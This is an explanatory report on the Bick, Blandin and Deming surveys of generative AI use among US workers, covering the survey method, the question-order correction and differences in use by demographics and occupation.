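# Who uses generative AI at work: the survey findings of Adam Blandin, Alexander Bick and David Deming

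## How the survey measured use of generative AI at work

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. It reached a mass market in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and economists soon disagreed about how much it would change productivity and employment. The answer depends partly on how many workers use it and which ones, but in early 2024 there was little systematic evidence on either for the United States. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Alexander Bick of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, Adam Blandin of Vanderbilt University and David Deming of Harvard University examined who uses the technology, how much they use it and what for. They found that between a quarter and a third of American workers used it for their jobs in late 2024, with higher use among younger workers, graduates, the better paid and men. These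 findings are based on what members of an online panel reported about themselves.

### The panel and the weights

The panel members answered the Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), an online survey of US adults aged 18 to 64 that has run since 2020. Its designers modelled it on the Current Population Survey (CPS), the government's monthly labour force survey, and copied the CPS questions on jobs, hours and pay word for word where they could. Where the two surveys overlap, Bick, Blandin and Deming can check their sample against the much larger CPS sample.

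Qualtrics, a commercial survey company, supplies the respondents from its panel of about 15 million people, who signed up online. In August 2024 Bick, Blandin and Deming paid $6.90 for each completed survey, which took about ten and a half minutes, and the respondent received 30 to 50% of the fee. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that the panel "is not a random sample of the U.S. population", since people who never join survey panels have no chance of being selected.

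Bick, Blandin and Deming set quotas and had Qualtrics target its invitations so that respondents would match the US population on sex, age, race and ethnicity, education, marital status, number of children, household income and region. Qualtrics also dropped anyone who finished in less than half the median time or would not promise to answer carefully, and its staff then removed responses that looked suspicious. The quotas mostly worked, but in the pooled August and November 2024 sample, 27.1% of employed respondents had no more than a high school education, against 32.8% in the CPS, and managers were overrepresented.

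Weighting corrects the remaining mismatch between the sample and the CPS. The method, called raking, adjusts for one characteristic at a time. If the sample has too few people without a degree, each of them is counted as slightly more than one person so that the education shares equal those in the CPS. This slightly shifts the age shares, so the procedure then adjusts the weights for age, region and so on, and repeats the cycle until all the shares match at once. Bick, Blandin and Deming raked on 48 sets of shares, including those for employment status and broad occupation, with 295 categories in total.

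Raking balances the sample only on the traits used for weighting. If 55-year-old electricians who answer surveys for a few dollars are keener on new software than those who don't, the weighted sample will overstate use among electricians, and the weights won't show it. Bick and colleagues test for this kind of bias indirectly, by checking traits that they neither set quotas for nor weighted on. Industry shares match well. In the published version's appendix, they report a correlation with the CPS of 0.89 before weighting and 0.91 after. Graduates' college majors fit less well (0.83 and 0.86, against another government survey), and the most over-represented major is computing, mathematics and statistics. This discrepancy is small, but it is in the direction that would overstate AI use.

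### What respondents had to answer

Respondents first read a short definition of generative AI, with ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples. In the 2024 waves, Bick, Blandin and Deming then asked whether they had heard of it. Anyone who said no skipped the remaining questions on the subject and counted as a non-user. Employed respondents who said yes were asked, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?", the question used for the headline figure. Its wording follows a question about computers first asked in the CPS in 1984, which lets them compare the two technologies.

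The question sets no time limit and no minimum. Someone who drafts every email with ChatGPT can answer yes, and so can someone who turns to it every couple of months. The authors therefore asked users on how many days they had used it for work in the previous week, and for how long on those days. This gives three different measures:

- the adoption rate at work, which is the share of employed respondents who answer yes;
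- weekly use, which means use for work on at least one day of the previous week;
- daily use, which means use on every workday of that week.

In the February 2025 version of the paper, Bick and colleagues report that 26.5% of workers said they used generative AI at work. 22.9% had used it in the past week, and 9.0%, about a third of users, used it every working day. On the days they used it, 21% of users spent less than 15 minutes with it and 32% spent an hour or more.

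### Three versions of the 2024 figures

Several adoption rates for 2024 are in circulation, all from the same survey.

| Version of the paper | Survey wave | Employed respondents | Adoption rate at work | Weekly use | Daily use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2024 | August 2024 | 3,216 | 28.0% | 24.2% | 10.6% |
| February 2025 | August and November 2024, pooled | 6,951 | 26.5% | 22.9% | 9.0% |
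| Published (*Management Science*, 2026) | August 2024 | 3,238 | 33.3% | 28.2% | 12.1% |
| Published (*Management Science*, 2026) | November 2024 | 3,697 | 31.0% | 26.4% | 9.1% |

The estimate dipped from 28.0% to 26.5% because Bick, Blandin and Deming added the November wave, when use was lower. The rise to 33.3% and 31.0% came from the same answers in the same two waves, which they reweighted after discovering a fault in the order of their questions. The corrected figures appeared in an October 2025 revision of their St. Louis Fed working paper, before the journal published the article.

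### The awareness experiment

The problem was the opening question, which asked respondents whether they had heard of generative AI. In August 2025, Bick, Blandin and Deming randomly assigned respondents to two groups. Group 1 got the old sequence, which began with that question. Group 2 was first asked whether they used generative AI, and those who did not were then asked why. One of the reasons they could choose was that they had never heard of it.

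In Group 1, 79.6% of respondents said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% in Group 2. Respondents were randomly assigned to a question order, so the order probably explains the gap. Bick and colleagues suspect that some respondents said no because they correctly guessed that this would shorten the survey. Among those who said they had heard of generative AI, the share using it was similar in both groups. So the people who said no to shorten the survey included users as well as non-users, and the old order understated use.

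To correct this, Bick, Blandin and Deming gave users in Group 1 more weight relative to non-users, until usage in Group 1 matched usage in Group 2. They then applied the same adjustment to the 2024 waves, in which everyone had seen the old order. The adjustment adds 5 to 6 percentage points to estimated usage. It assumes that the bias was the same a year earlier, which they support by showing that awareness under the old order had barely changed (79.4% in August 2024). This is reasonable evidence for the overall size of the bias, but weaker evidence that the bias had been the same within every group of workers.

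The awareness gap explains only part of the correction. Dividing 88.4 by 79.6 gives 1.11, and raising the pooled 26.5% by that factor gives a little over 29%, whereas the two published figures average about 32%. This is probably because Bick, Blandin and Deming fitted the weights to Group 2's usage rather than its awareness. Use among aware respondents was "similar" in the two groups but may not have been identical, and any small difference would also affect the correction. Treating Group 2's answers as accurate is also a judgement, since nobody observed what either group did at work.

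Bick, Blandin and Deming say the correction raises levels of use "without altering any qualitative patterns in the results", which matters for comparing groups of workers. If people with less schooling had been more likely to take the early exit, the original data would have exaggerated the gap between them and graduates. The researchers could allow for that because they based the adjustment on sex, age, education and employment status, along with use at work and at home. They did not include occupation or pay, so if warehouse workers took the exit more often than other people of the same age, sex and schooling, the published figures still understate their use.

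The correction also widens gaps measured in percentage points. For example, if two groups have adoption rates of 30% and 20%, raising both by a fifth makes them 36% and 24%. The gap grows from 10 points to 12, although the first group is still one and a half times as likely to use generative AI. Percentage-point gaps in the February 2025 version are therefore not directly comparable with those in the published version.

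### Checks against other surveys

In December 2024 Blandin, Bick and Deming put their questions to a second panel, the Survey of Working Arrangements and Attitudes, which a different company recruits. In that survey, 27.1% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 26.5% in the RPS before the correction. Daily use matched less well, at 6.6% compared with 9.0%. The similar overall rates are reassuring about Qualtrics's recruitment, but they don't test the questions, which were the researchers' own in both surveys, or online panels in general.

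The Pew Research Center provides a better test of the online method because it draws its sample from postal addresses and includes people without internet access. In February 2024, Pew found that 27% of adults aged 18 to 64 had ever used ChatGPT. Bick and colleagues found 29% in their August and November waves, but later reweighting raised the RPS figure to 32.3%, which widened the gap. Part of the difference may be real growth, since Pew asked at least six months earlier. Pew also asked about any use of ChatGPT, not just use at work, so its survey cannot confirm the rate for work.

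More recent comparisons are mixed. Gallup surveyed 23,717 employees in February 2026, and Tom's Hardware's *Half of all US employees now use artificial intelligence at work* reports that half of them used AI in their jobs at least occasionally. The RPS figure for that quarter is lower, at 43.4%, as expected given that Gallup asked about AI of any kind. Frequent use is harder to reconcile. Gallup found that 28% used AI daily or weekly, and Chalfant (2026), in *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace*, reports the same 28% for weekly use from a study with Gallup published that October. The RPS had already reached 27% for weekly use in late 2024, with a narrower definition of the technology, and has risen since. Either the RPS panel contains more habitual users than the workforce does, or similar people answer the two sets of questions differently.

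Surveys of firms produce much lower numbers. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 41% of workers using generative AI in the November 2025 RPS with Census Bureau data in which about 18% of firms had adopted AI. The two figures can both be right because the first is a share of workers and the second a share of firms, and an employee can use ChatGPT in a browser even if the employer hasn't adopted AI.

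Two remaining sources of error would bias the figures in opposite directions. In their latest paper, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), Bick, Blandin and colleagues acknowledge that panel respondents may differ from other workers in unrecorded ways that affect AI use. Lack of internet access is a minor part of this, since about 97% of working-age Americans live in a household with internet access. Willingness to join a panel is the larger unknown, and it would probably push the figures up. Workers may also use generative AI without recognizing it. For example, an office worker whose email program suggests replies may not think of that as generative AI and may answer no. The survey listed embedded products such as Microsoft Copilot, but only people who had already said they used generative AI saw the list. Unrecognized use would push the figures down, and more so as software companies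 build AI into ordinary programs.

### The level since 2024

Bick, Blandin and Deming have repeated the survey every quarter, with about 5,000 respondents each time. The corrected rate barely changed at first, from 32.9% in a June 2024 pilot to 32.7% in February 2025. It then rose every quarter, according to their published series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, reaching 35.1% in May 2025, 37.4% in August, 40.7% in November, 43.4% in February 2026 and 45.2% in May 2026.

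Use of generative AI at work fell in August 2026 after earlier increases. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*, the researchers' public site, puts the adoption rate at 40.5%, almost the same as in November 2025. The share of work hours spent using generative AI also fell, to 5.3% from the 6.3% that Nordqvist (2026) recorded for May in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI at work*. With roughly 3,500 employed respondents per wave, chance alone would usually move the adoption rate by no more than two or three points between quarters. Weighting widens that margin somewhat, but the 4.7-point fall is still large. Summer holidays are a poor explanation, because the rate rose between May and August in 2025.

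Some outside evidence supports a decline. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* lists a survey by Hartley and colleagues in which use at work fell, although Gallup's figures were still rising. The drop in the August survey could reflect a real decline in use or a change in who answered, and one wave is not enough to tell which.

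## Differences by age, education, gender and pay

Some groups of workers were twice as likely as others to use generative AI for their jobs in 2024. The table gives each group's rate of use at work in the June, August and pooled samples, before the reweighting that later raised the rates. Bick and colleagues reported the June and August rates in the September 2024 version of their paper and the pooled rates in the February 2025 version.

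| Group | June 2024 pilot | August 2024 | August and November 2024, pooled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men | 29.1% | 32.2% | 29.1% |
| Women | 21.5% | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Age 18–29 | 26.0% | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| Age 30–39 | 31.9% | 34.6% | 31.0% |
| Age 40–49 | 22.5% | 29.5% | 30.5% |
| Age 50–64 | 21.8% | 16.7% | 17.5% |
| No bachelor's degree | 17.2% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| Bachelor's degree | 32.6% | 39.4% | 36.2% |
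| Graduate degree | 46.7% | 40.9% | 41.1% |
| Employed respondents | 1,576 | 3,216 | 6,951 |

The pooled rates are the most reliable because they include the most people. Much of what follows uses the August sample because it comes with more detail, including degree subject and a regression.

### Age

Age made little difference before 50. In the pooled data, the rates for the three younger groups are within 2.3 percentage points of one another, and the rate then falls from 30.5% to 17.5% at 50. The rate also drops at 50 in the August data, but workers in their forties were already about five points below those in their thirties. In the June pilot, the rate barely falls at 50, from 22.5% to 21.8%, but the pilot had only a few hundred people in each age group, so it is weak evidence against the two larger samples.

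The oldest group covers ages 50 to 64, so the published rates don't show whether use drops sharply at 50 or declines gradually after that. A survey from a single year also can't separate the effect of age from the effect of belonging to a generation that learned to work without such tools.

Older workers who did use generative AI also used it less often. In August 2024, 5.5% of workers aged 50 to 64 had used it on every workday of the previous week, compared with 14.5% of those in their thirties. These daily users made up a third of all users in the older group and about 42% in the younger group.

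### Education and degree subject

The largest difference by education comes at the bachelor's degree. In August the rate doubled at that point, from 19.6% to 39.4%, and was barely higher, at 40.9%, among people with a graduate degree. In the pooled data, the rate rises by 18 points at the bachelor's degree and by about five more at the graduate degree. The August gap between the two degree groups was wider for daily use, with 18.7% of workers with a graduate degree using generative AI every workday, compared with 14.5% of those with only a bachelor's degree.

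The size of the jump at the bachelor's degree partly reflects how Bick and colleagues grouped people. Their lowest education category covers 58% of American workers, from those who never finished high school to those with a two-year associate's degree. Even if use rose steadily with education within that category, the chart would still show a jump.

Among graduates, use also varied by degree subject. In August, 46.0% of those who had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics (STEM) used generative AI at work, as did 40.0% of those who had studied business, communication or economics. The rate for graduates in other subjects was 22.4%, about three points above that of workers without a degree.

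At least one of these three rates is probably too low. Together the groups cover graduates of every subject, so their rates should average about 40%, the rate reported for all graduates. That would require STEM graduates to outnumber "other" graduates by about three to one, which is implausible when "other" includes education, psychology, history, literature and the arts. The ranking is more reliable than the gaps between the rates, since the June pilot put the subjects in the same order (44.8%, 29.5% and 21.6%).

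### Pay

In the August data, generative AI use at work rises with weekly earnings until about the 85th percentile and then declines slightly. Bick and colleagues put the turning point at roughly the 80th percentile in the pooled data.

Blandin, Bick and Deming present use by pay as a smoothed curve, not as rates for pay bands, which makes the decline at the top hard to judge. The smoothing method, kernel density estimation, draws on the observations on both sides of each point. Near the 100th percentile there are no observations above, so without a correction the curve bends downwards there whether or not use really falls. They mention no correction in the notes to the charts, and the curve for computer use in 1984 has the same dip. The August chart also excludes the top 1% of earners. The rise through the middle of the distribution is therefore good evidence that better-paid workers used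 generative AI more, but the decline among the highest paid may be partly an artefact.

Weekly earnings also depend on both hourly pay and hours worked. Someone near the bottom may have a low wage or a well-paid job for two days a week, and the curve doesn't show which.

### Gender

In August 2024, men were 1.4 times as likely as women to use generative AI for work (32.2% against 23.3%). Among users, frequency did not differ by gender, and about 38% of both men and women used it every workday.

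The February 2025 version gives two different figures for the pooled gender gap. The gap is 7.5 points in the text but 5.6 points in the chart, which shows rates of 29.1% for men and 23.5% for women. The chart is more likely to be right. Women make up about 47% of American workers, and weighting the chart's two rates by that share gives 26.5%, the same overall rate that Bick and colleagues report.

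The smaller pooled gap means that men's and women's rates were much closer in November than in August. Adding the November answers lowered the men's rate by three points and left the women's almost unchanged. If the two waves count roughly in proportion to their size, the November rates were about 26% for men and 24% for women. The gap would then have shrunk from nine points to two or three in three months. Sampling error in each wave's gap is about three and a half points either way, so this change is only slightly more than chance would usually produce. The change is too small to establish that women were catching up, but it is a good reason to prefer the pooled gap of 5.6 points to the widely quoted nine.

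### What remains after adjustment

All the differences so far are raw gaps, which compare two groups without accounting for the other ways they differ. Men and women hold different jobs, for example, and a raw gender gap could simply reflect that. An adjusted gap compares people who are alike in the other characteristics a survey has recorded.

Bick and colleagues estimate adjusted gaps for August 2024 with a linear regression. Each worker counts as 1 if they use generative AI at work and 0 if they don't. The regression estimates how many points to add or subtract for sex, age group, education and each of 12 broad occupation groups so that the totals fit the answers as closely as possible.

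| Comparison, August 2024 | Raw gap (points) | Adjusted gap (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women compared with men | −8.9 | −8.5 |
| Age 18–29 compared with 30–39 | −0.1 | +1.5 |
| Age 40–49 compared with 30–39 | −5.1 | −6.2 |
| Age 50–64 compared with 30–39 | −17.9 | −18.8 |
| Bachelor's degree compared with no degree | +19.8 | +16.2 |
| Graduate degree compared with no degree | +21.3 | +17.0 |

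Adjusting for sex, age and broad occupation removes about a fifth of the education gap, as one would expect if graduates more often hold the management and computing jobs where use is highest. Adjusting for sex, education and occupation slightly widens the gap for workers over 50, so differences in jobs and schooling don't explain why they use generative AI less.

The regression's controls, which include occupation group, shrink the gender gap by less than half a point. This suggests that the gap doesn't arise mainly because women work in occupations with little use for generative AI. But men and women may still do different work within the same occupation group, because the groups are broad. Surgeons and nurses, for example, are both health practitioners. Two influences could also cancel out, for example if women's schooling raised their use while their occupations lowered it. The regression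 covers only August, when the raw gap was unusually wide, so its estimate of 8.5 points is probably too high for 2024 as a whole.

The regression also gives a predicted probability of use for any combination of characteristics. It starts from a man aged 30 to 39 with no degree who works in personal services, a group that includes cleaning, catering and care work. His predicted probability is 20.7%. For a man of the same age with a bachelor's degree and a job in management, the calculation is

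20.7 + 16.2 (bachelor's degree) + 27.2 (management) = 64.1%.

For a woman aged 50 to 64 without a degree who works in an office or administrative job, it is

20.7 − 8.5 (female) − 18.8 (age 50–64) + 7.7 (office work) = 1.1%.

The predictions of 64% and 1% show how far the differences can add up, but the 1% is not a credible estimate. If the same woman worked in personal services, her predicted probability would be −6.5%, which is impossible. A linear model subtracts the same 8.5 points for every woman, whether a comparable man's chance of using generative AI is 64% or 10%, but the gap in points must narrow as use approaches zero. The adjusted gaps are reasonable averages across the workforce, but the predictions are too low for people who combine several characteristics associated with low use. A logistic regression would suit these cases better because it keeps every prediction between 0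 and 100%.

### A larger gender gap in Denmark

Humlum and Vestergaard asked a representative sample of Danish workers in eleven occupations whether they used ChatGPT for their jobs. Bick and colleagues write in the September 2024 version of their paper that the differences between groups in Denmark resemble the American ones, except that the gender gap is much larger, at about 20 points. The February 2025 version conflicts with this on gender. There they write that usage rates by age, education and gender are similar in the two countries, and they don't mention the 20-point gap.

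A gap of 20 percentage points in Denmark would be consistent with a gap of 5.6 or 8.9 points in the United States, because the Danish survey covered eleven occupations and one product, while the American survey covered all jobs and any generative AI. If use was high in the chosen occupations, the gap in percentage points also had more room to be wide. Still, the Danish result makes it less likely that the American gap is a quirk of one online panel, and it suggests that the difference persists among people in similar jobs.

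### Use outside work

Differences in use outside work are similar but mostly smaller in relative terms. In August 2024, 36.1% of men and 29.4% of women aged 18 to 64, including those without a job, used generative AI outside work. This gap of nearly seven points suggests that employers and job duties do not fully explain the gender gap at work.

Private use of generative AI fell with age, from 41.3% of people under 30 to 35.0% of those in their thirties, 32.9% of those in their forties and 25.0% of those aged 50 to 64. At work, however, the two youngest groups were equally likely to use it. A quarter of the oldest group used it privately, but only a sixth of workers that age used it for their jobs, so some older people who were comfortable with the technology probably had no use for it at work or weren't allowed to use it there.

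Outside work, 26.8% of people without a degree used generative AI, compared with 42.8% of those with a bachelor's degree and 43.0% of those with a graduate degree. People with a degree were about 1.6 times as likely as those without one to use it outside work, and twice as likely to use it at work. Pew's survey of ChatGPT use also found higher rates among younger and better-educated adults. This supports the age and education patterns for use in general, but doesn't confirm the size of the gaps at work.

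### Whether the gaps have narrowed since 2024

Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that use still differed systematically by age and education, and also by occupation, industry and size of firm. They surveyed workers in the United States and six European countries through a different online panel, in mid-2025 and again in early 2026. In the second round, 43% of the American workers and 32% of the Europeans used generative AI for their jobs. The American figure was almost the same as in the RPS that quarter.

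Bick and colleagues found that differences in the make-up of the workforce accounted for 55% of the American lead over Europe. Occupation, industry and firm size contributed more than demographics did. The age and education gaps could still be large, because even a large gap between young and old contributes nothing to the difference between two countries with the same mix of ages.

There is much less evidence on whether each gap has narrowed. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) announced their public tracker in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, and the breakdowns they listed were by industry and occupation. In their 2026 study of work tasks, Bick and colleagues use sex, age and education only as statistical controls and do not report adoption rates for these groups.

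Generative AI use has almost certainly risen since late 2024 among workers without a bachelor's degree, who are about 57% of the workforce. Their rate then was roughly 22%, if the later correction raised it by a fifth, as it did for workers overall. If that rate had not changed by May 2026, when 45.2% of all workers used generative AI, more than three quarters of graduates would have had to be users, up from fewer than half, which is unlikely. Whether use rose faster or slower among workers without degrees than among graduates is unknown. The overall rate also can't show how the gender gap has changed, because men and women are such similar shares of the workforce that many different combinations of rates would produce the same average. The quarterly survey has recorded sex, age and education throughout, so Blandin, Bick and Deming could answer both questions from data they already hold.

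## Differences by occupation and among workers in the same job

Generative AI use varies more by occupation than by age, education or gender. In August 2024, graduates were twice as likely as other workers to use it for their jobs, but people in computer and mathematical jobs were four times as likely as people in personal services. Even so, half of the workers in computer and mathematical jobs did not use it, and one in eight personal service workers did.

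### Rates by occupation group

Bick and colleagues matched respondents' job titles to the government's occupation codes and combined the codes into twelve groups. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) repeated this with three survey waves from 2025 and also estimated the share of working time that users spent using generative AI.

| Occupation group | Use at work, August 2024 | Use at work, February–August 2025 | Share of users' work hours spent using AI, 2025 |
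| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and mathematical | 49.6% | 63.4% | 16.9% |
| Management | 49.0% | 54.1% | 16.9% |
| Business and finance | 41.6% | 42.3% | 10.8% |
| Education | 38.4% | 43.0% | 12.0% |
| Arts, entertainment and media | 30.6% | 55.3% | 16.6% |
| Architecture, engineering and science | 29.1% | 40.6% | 9.3% |
| Health practitioners | 28.3% | 30.2% | 11.0% |
| Sales | 24.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |
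| Blue-collar | 22.1% | 27.6% | 13.3% |
| Legal and social services | 20.0% | 42.5% | 13.4% |
| Office and administrative | 19.7% | 26.7% | 17.8% |
| Personal services | 12.5% | 19.1% | 13.1% |

Blue-collar workers, who include builders, mechanics, factory workers and drivers, were slightly more likely to use generative AI in 2024 than office and administrative staff. Managers were the most frequent users, with 22.3% using it every workday, compared with 17.3% of computer and mathematical workers.

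The 2025 rates include the correction for question order, but the August 2024 rates don't. That correction raised the overall August rate by about a fifth, so only a larger rise is good evidence of growth. The rates for legal and social services and for the arts group clearly rose by more than that. Both groups are small, however, and the arts label changed between the two sources, so its membership may have changed too. The rates for business and finance and for health practitioners did not rise by more than a fifth.

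The time estimates are approximate because respondents chose from wide bands, such as one to four hours a day. The estimates vary much less across occupations than the rates of use do, and the occupations rank differently on the two measures. Few office and administrative staff use generative AI, but those who do spend a larger share of their working hours using it than users in any other occupational group.

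The 46.0% rate for STEM in the 2024 survey covers people with STEM degrees, whatever their current job. Among people working in architecture, engineering and science, the rate was 29.1%, close to the 28.0% for all workers. Computing jobs are counted separately, and many STEM graduates probably work in those or in management.

Education and sex also account for much of the lead that engineers and scientists have. Their rate was 16.6 points above that of personal service workers, but Bick and colleagues put the adjusted gap at 5.9 points. That gap has a standard error of 5.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. Computer and mathematical workers and managers keep most of their lead over personal service workers after adjustment. The lead falls from 37.1 points to 25.8 for computer and mathematical workers, and from 36.5 to 27.2 for managers.

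Use in August 2024 ranged by industry from 51.2% in finance, information and real estate to 15.2% in leisure, accommodation and other services. In the pooled August and November data, Bick and colleagues found a rate of 58% in information services alone.

### Exposure scores and actual use

Generative AI use may differ between occupations because the technology is more useful in some jobs than in others. Economists try to predict how useful it will be with exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could assist. They calculate these scores without observing whether anyone in the occupation uses AI.

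Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock published a widely used set of scores in 2024. They used a government database that lists the tasks in each occupation. For each task, they judged whether a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT, could at least double a worker's productivity. In the simplest case, an occupation's score is the share of its tasks that meet this standard, so an occupation with 12 such tasks out of 20 scores 60%.

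Across the twelve occupation groups, Bick and colleagues found a correlation of 0.67 between exposure and actual use in 2024, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. This estimate is imprecise because there are only twelve groups. If they were a random sample of occupations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

Managers used generative AI more than their exposure score predicted, while office and administrative staff and legal and social service workers used it less. Bick and colleagues suggest that the scores may be wrong about which tasks benefit, or that adoption costs or regulation may limit use in some occupations. The 2024 data can't separate these explanations.

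### Detailed occupations in 2025 and 2026

Generative AI use also differs between jobs within the same broad occupational group. For *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick and colleagues, including Tyler Schumacher of Vanderbilt University, pooled four survey waves from August 2025 to May 2026 to calculate rates of use for detailed occupations. The pooled sample had about 13,900 employed respondents.

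Over 80% of these occupations had a usage rate above 20%. About 40% had a rate between 20% and 50%, and about 15% had a rate above 70%. Bick and colleagues weight the occupations by size, so these percentages are closer to shares of the workforce than to shares of job titles.

Bick, Blandin and Deming showed each respondent up to ten important tasks from their occupation and asked which ones they did. Users of generative AI then marked the tasks for which they regularly used it. Rates were lower for single tasks than for occupations, because a worker who uses AI for any part of the job counts as a user. The highest rate was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and only 2.8% of tasks exceeded 50%. The occupations with the highest use therefore tend to combine several tasks that AI often assists, rather than depend on one task for which nearly everyone uses it.

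The next table compares actual use in some of these occupations with the use that Bick and colleagues predicted from the exposure scores.

| Occupation | Actual use | Predicted use |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer and information research scientists | 87.3% | 55.1% |
| Chief executives | 79.7% | 52.4% |
| Special education teachers | 70.9% | 38.6% |
| Construction equipment operators | 60.7% | 19.5% |
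| Customer service representatives | 30.1% | 61.0% |
| Bank tellers | 18.1% | 51.8% |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8% | 61.0% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6% | 54.0% |

Bick and colleagues fitted a straight line to the exposure scores and rates of AI use of all the occupations, and read each prediction off that line. The 54.0% for receptionists is roughly the average rate expected among occupations with the same score. Several occupations share a prediction of 61.0%, the highest in the published lists, probably because they have the maximum score. If so, any occupation where 80% of workers use AI will exceed its prediction, whatever its exposure score.

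Some of these rates rest on very few people, because the minimum for inclusion was 20 respondents. With 20 respondents and a true rate of 50%, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.112, or about 11 percentage points.

With only 20 respondents, chance could easily move the estimate by 20 points in either direction. Occupations with unusual samples are also more likely to appear in lists of the largest gaps. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain the 41-point gap for construction equipment operators, even with so few respondents, but miscoded job titles or careless answers could have added to it. The overall ranking is more reliable, since occupation rates in November 2025 had correlations of about 0.8 with those in each of the other three waves.

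The low use among clerical workers is more convincing than the rate for any single occupation because it appears among receptionists, secretaries, tellers, data entry keyers and insurance clerks. Bick and colleagues suggest that these workers may have fewer technical skills, less to gain from working faster, or rules that keep confidential data out of AI tools. They think workers with unexpectedly high use often have more freedom to decide how they work. These explanations are plausible, but the survey didn't measure technical skill, workplace rules or autonomy.

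The two best measures of occupations' exposure to AI account for 50% and 53% of the variation in generative AI use across detailed occupations. A 2018 measure, designed for an earlier generation of machine learning, accounts for less than 1%.

### How much occupation explains

Occupation is a much weaker predictor of whether a particular person uses generative AI. Bick and colleagues find that detailed occupation explains 17.6% of the variation in use between workers (adjusted R-squared), while the two best exposure scores explain only 8 to 9%.

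A small share of variation explained can go with a large gap between groups. Suppose that two groups of equal size have adoption rates of 20% and 40%, so that 30% of all workers are users. If each user counts as 1 and each non-user as 0, the variance across all workers is

0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

Each group's rate is 0.1 away from the average, so the variance between the groups is

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

Group membership therefore explains 0.01 / 0.21, or about 5%, of the variation. People in one group are twice as likely to be users, but both groups contain many users and even more non-users. The education gap in 2024 was about this size.

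The average rate over the four waves is about 42%. By the same arithmetic, the 17.6% corresponds to wide differences between occupations, whose rates typically lie about 20 points above or below that average. Occupation could explain all of the variation only if everyone in some occupations used generative AI and nobody in the others did.

Bick and colleagues also examined what predicts whether a worker uses AI for a given task, with about 55,600 combinations of worker and task.

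| Information included | Share of variation explained |
| --- | --- |
| The task | 11.2% |
| The task, plus education, race, sex and age | 12.7% |
| The task, plus the worker's individual identity | 44.0% |

Including individual identity gives each worker a separate term in the regression, which captures how likely that person is to use AI across all their tasks. The increase from 11.2% to 44.0% suggests that some people use it for much of their work while others with the same tasks use it for none. Demographic characteristics add only 1.5 percentage points, so most of this difference is between people of similar age, sex, race and schooling.

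Part of the jump to 44.0% just reflects the fact that some people use AI at work and others don't. Only people who used AI at work saw the follow-up question about tasks, and everyone else, more than half of workers, counts as a non-user for every task. Individual identity also covers anything that stays the same across a person's tasks, including their employer, so personality or skill doesn't necessarily explain the difference.

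### Employer encouragement

Employer encouragement may explain some of the differences in use between people in the same occupation. In August 2024, 27% of workers said their employer encouraged them to use generative AI. Bick and colleagues found that 82.9% of these workers used it, compared with 7.1% of those who reported no encouragement. About four-fifths of all users therefore reported encouragement.

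This is a far stronger relationship than the one with occupation. The variance between the encouraged and unencouraged groups is

0.27 × 0.73 × (0.829 − 0.071)² = 0.113,

and the total variance is about 0.200, so reported encouragement explains about 57% of the variation in use.

Encouragement probably doesn't cause all of that difference. Employers have more reason to encourage AI where it is useful, so programmers would probably hear more encouragement than cleaners, but they would probably also use AI more without it. The survey also recorded workers' impressions of their employer's attitude rather than the employer's policy, and people who already use AI may be more likely to notice a company announcement about it or to interpret a manager's tolerance as encouragement.

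In later surveys in the United States and six European countries, Bick and colleagues similarly found that workers were much more likely to use AI if their employers encouraged it or provided tools. Training did not strongly predict use. Differences in encouragement statistically accounted for nearly all of the American lead over Europe in AI use. They also found more AI use in firms with stronger personnel management, after adjusting for country, demographics and firm characteristics.

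Bick and colleagues write in the abstract of the published version of their 2024 study that "firm climate and policies play an important role in adoption patterns". The association is strong enough to make this plausible, but the comparisons can't show how many workers would start using AI if their employer encouraged it. A company could estimate this by encouraging randomly chosen teams first and comparing their AI use with that of the other teams.

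### Learning from experience

Bick and colleagues propose another reason why similar workers differ, which is that using generative AI for one purpose makes it easier to use for others. In their model, a worker uses AI for a task when

productivity gain ≥ task barrier + personal barrier + barrier specific to that worker and task.

The task barrier might be a confidentiality rule, which affects everyone who does the task. The personal barrier covers a worker's skills, beliefs and habits, and it falls with experience:

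personal barrier = initial barrier − (effect of experience × amount of experience).

Someone who learns to write good prompts for reports may then try AI for data analysis, while a colleague who has never used AI still has to learn the basics. If this account is right, workers within an occupation should use AI for more of their work as more of them gain experience.

It is hard to test because enthusiasm would produce much the same pattern. People with a low initial barrier start earlier and use AI for more things, even if they learn nothing from using it. Bick and colleagues ran three tests that differ in how well they deal with this problem.

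In the simplest comparison, current users who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users, after adjusting for occupation, age, sex and the number of tasks they performed. The average worker performed 4.7 of the listed tasks. The difference between the groups could reflect workers learning to use AI for more tasks over time, but early users were probably keener on AI from the start, as Bick and colleagues acknowledge.

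For the other two tests, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that affects a worker's AI use but should otherwise be unrelated to the worker's enthusiasm. Their variable was how often other people used AI for the tasks in the worker's job. If most people use AI for an analyst's other tasks, the analyst has more reason to start using it, however keen they are. They then tested whether the analyst also uses AI more for the remaining task.

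By this method, when AI use across a worker's other tasks is 10 points higher, use for the remaining task is 7.0 points higher, or 5.4 points after adjusting for broad occupation. The same method suggests that using AI at work raises the probability of using it outside work by about 50 points, with a standard error of 13.

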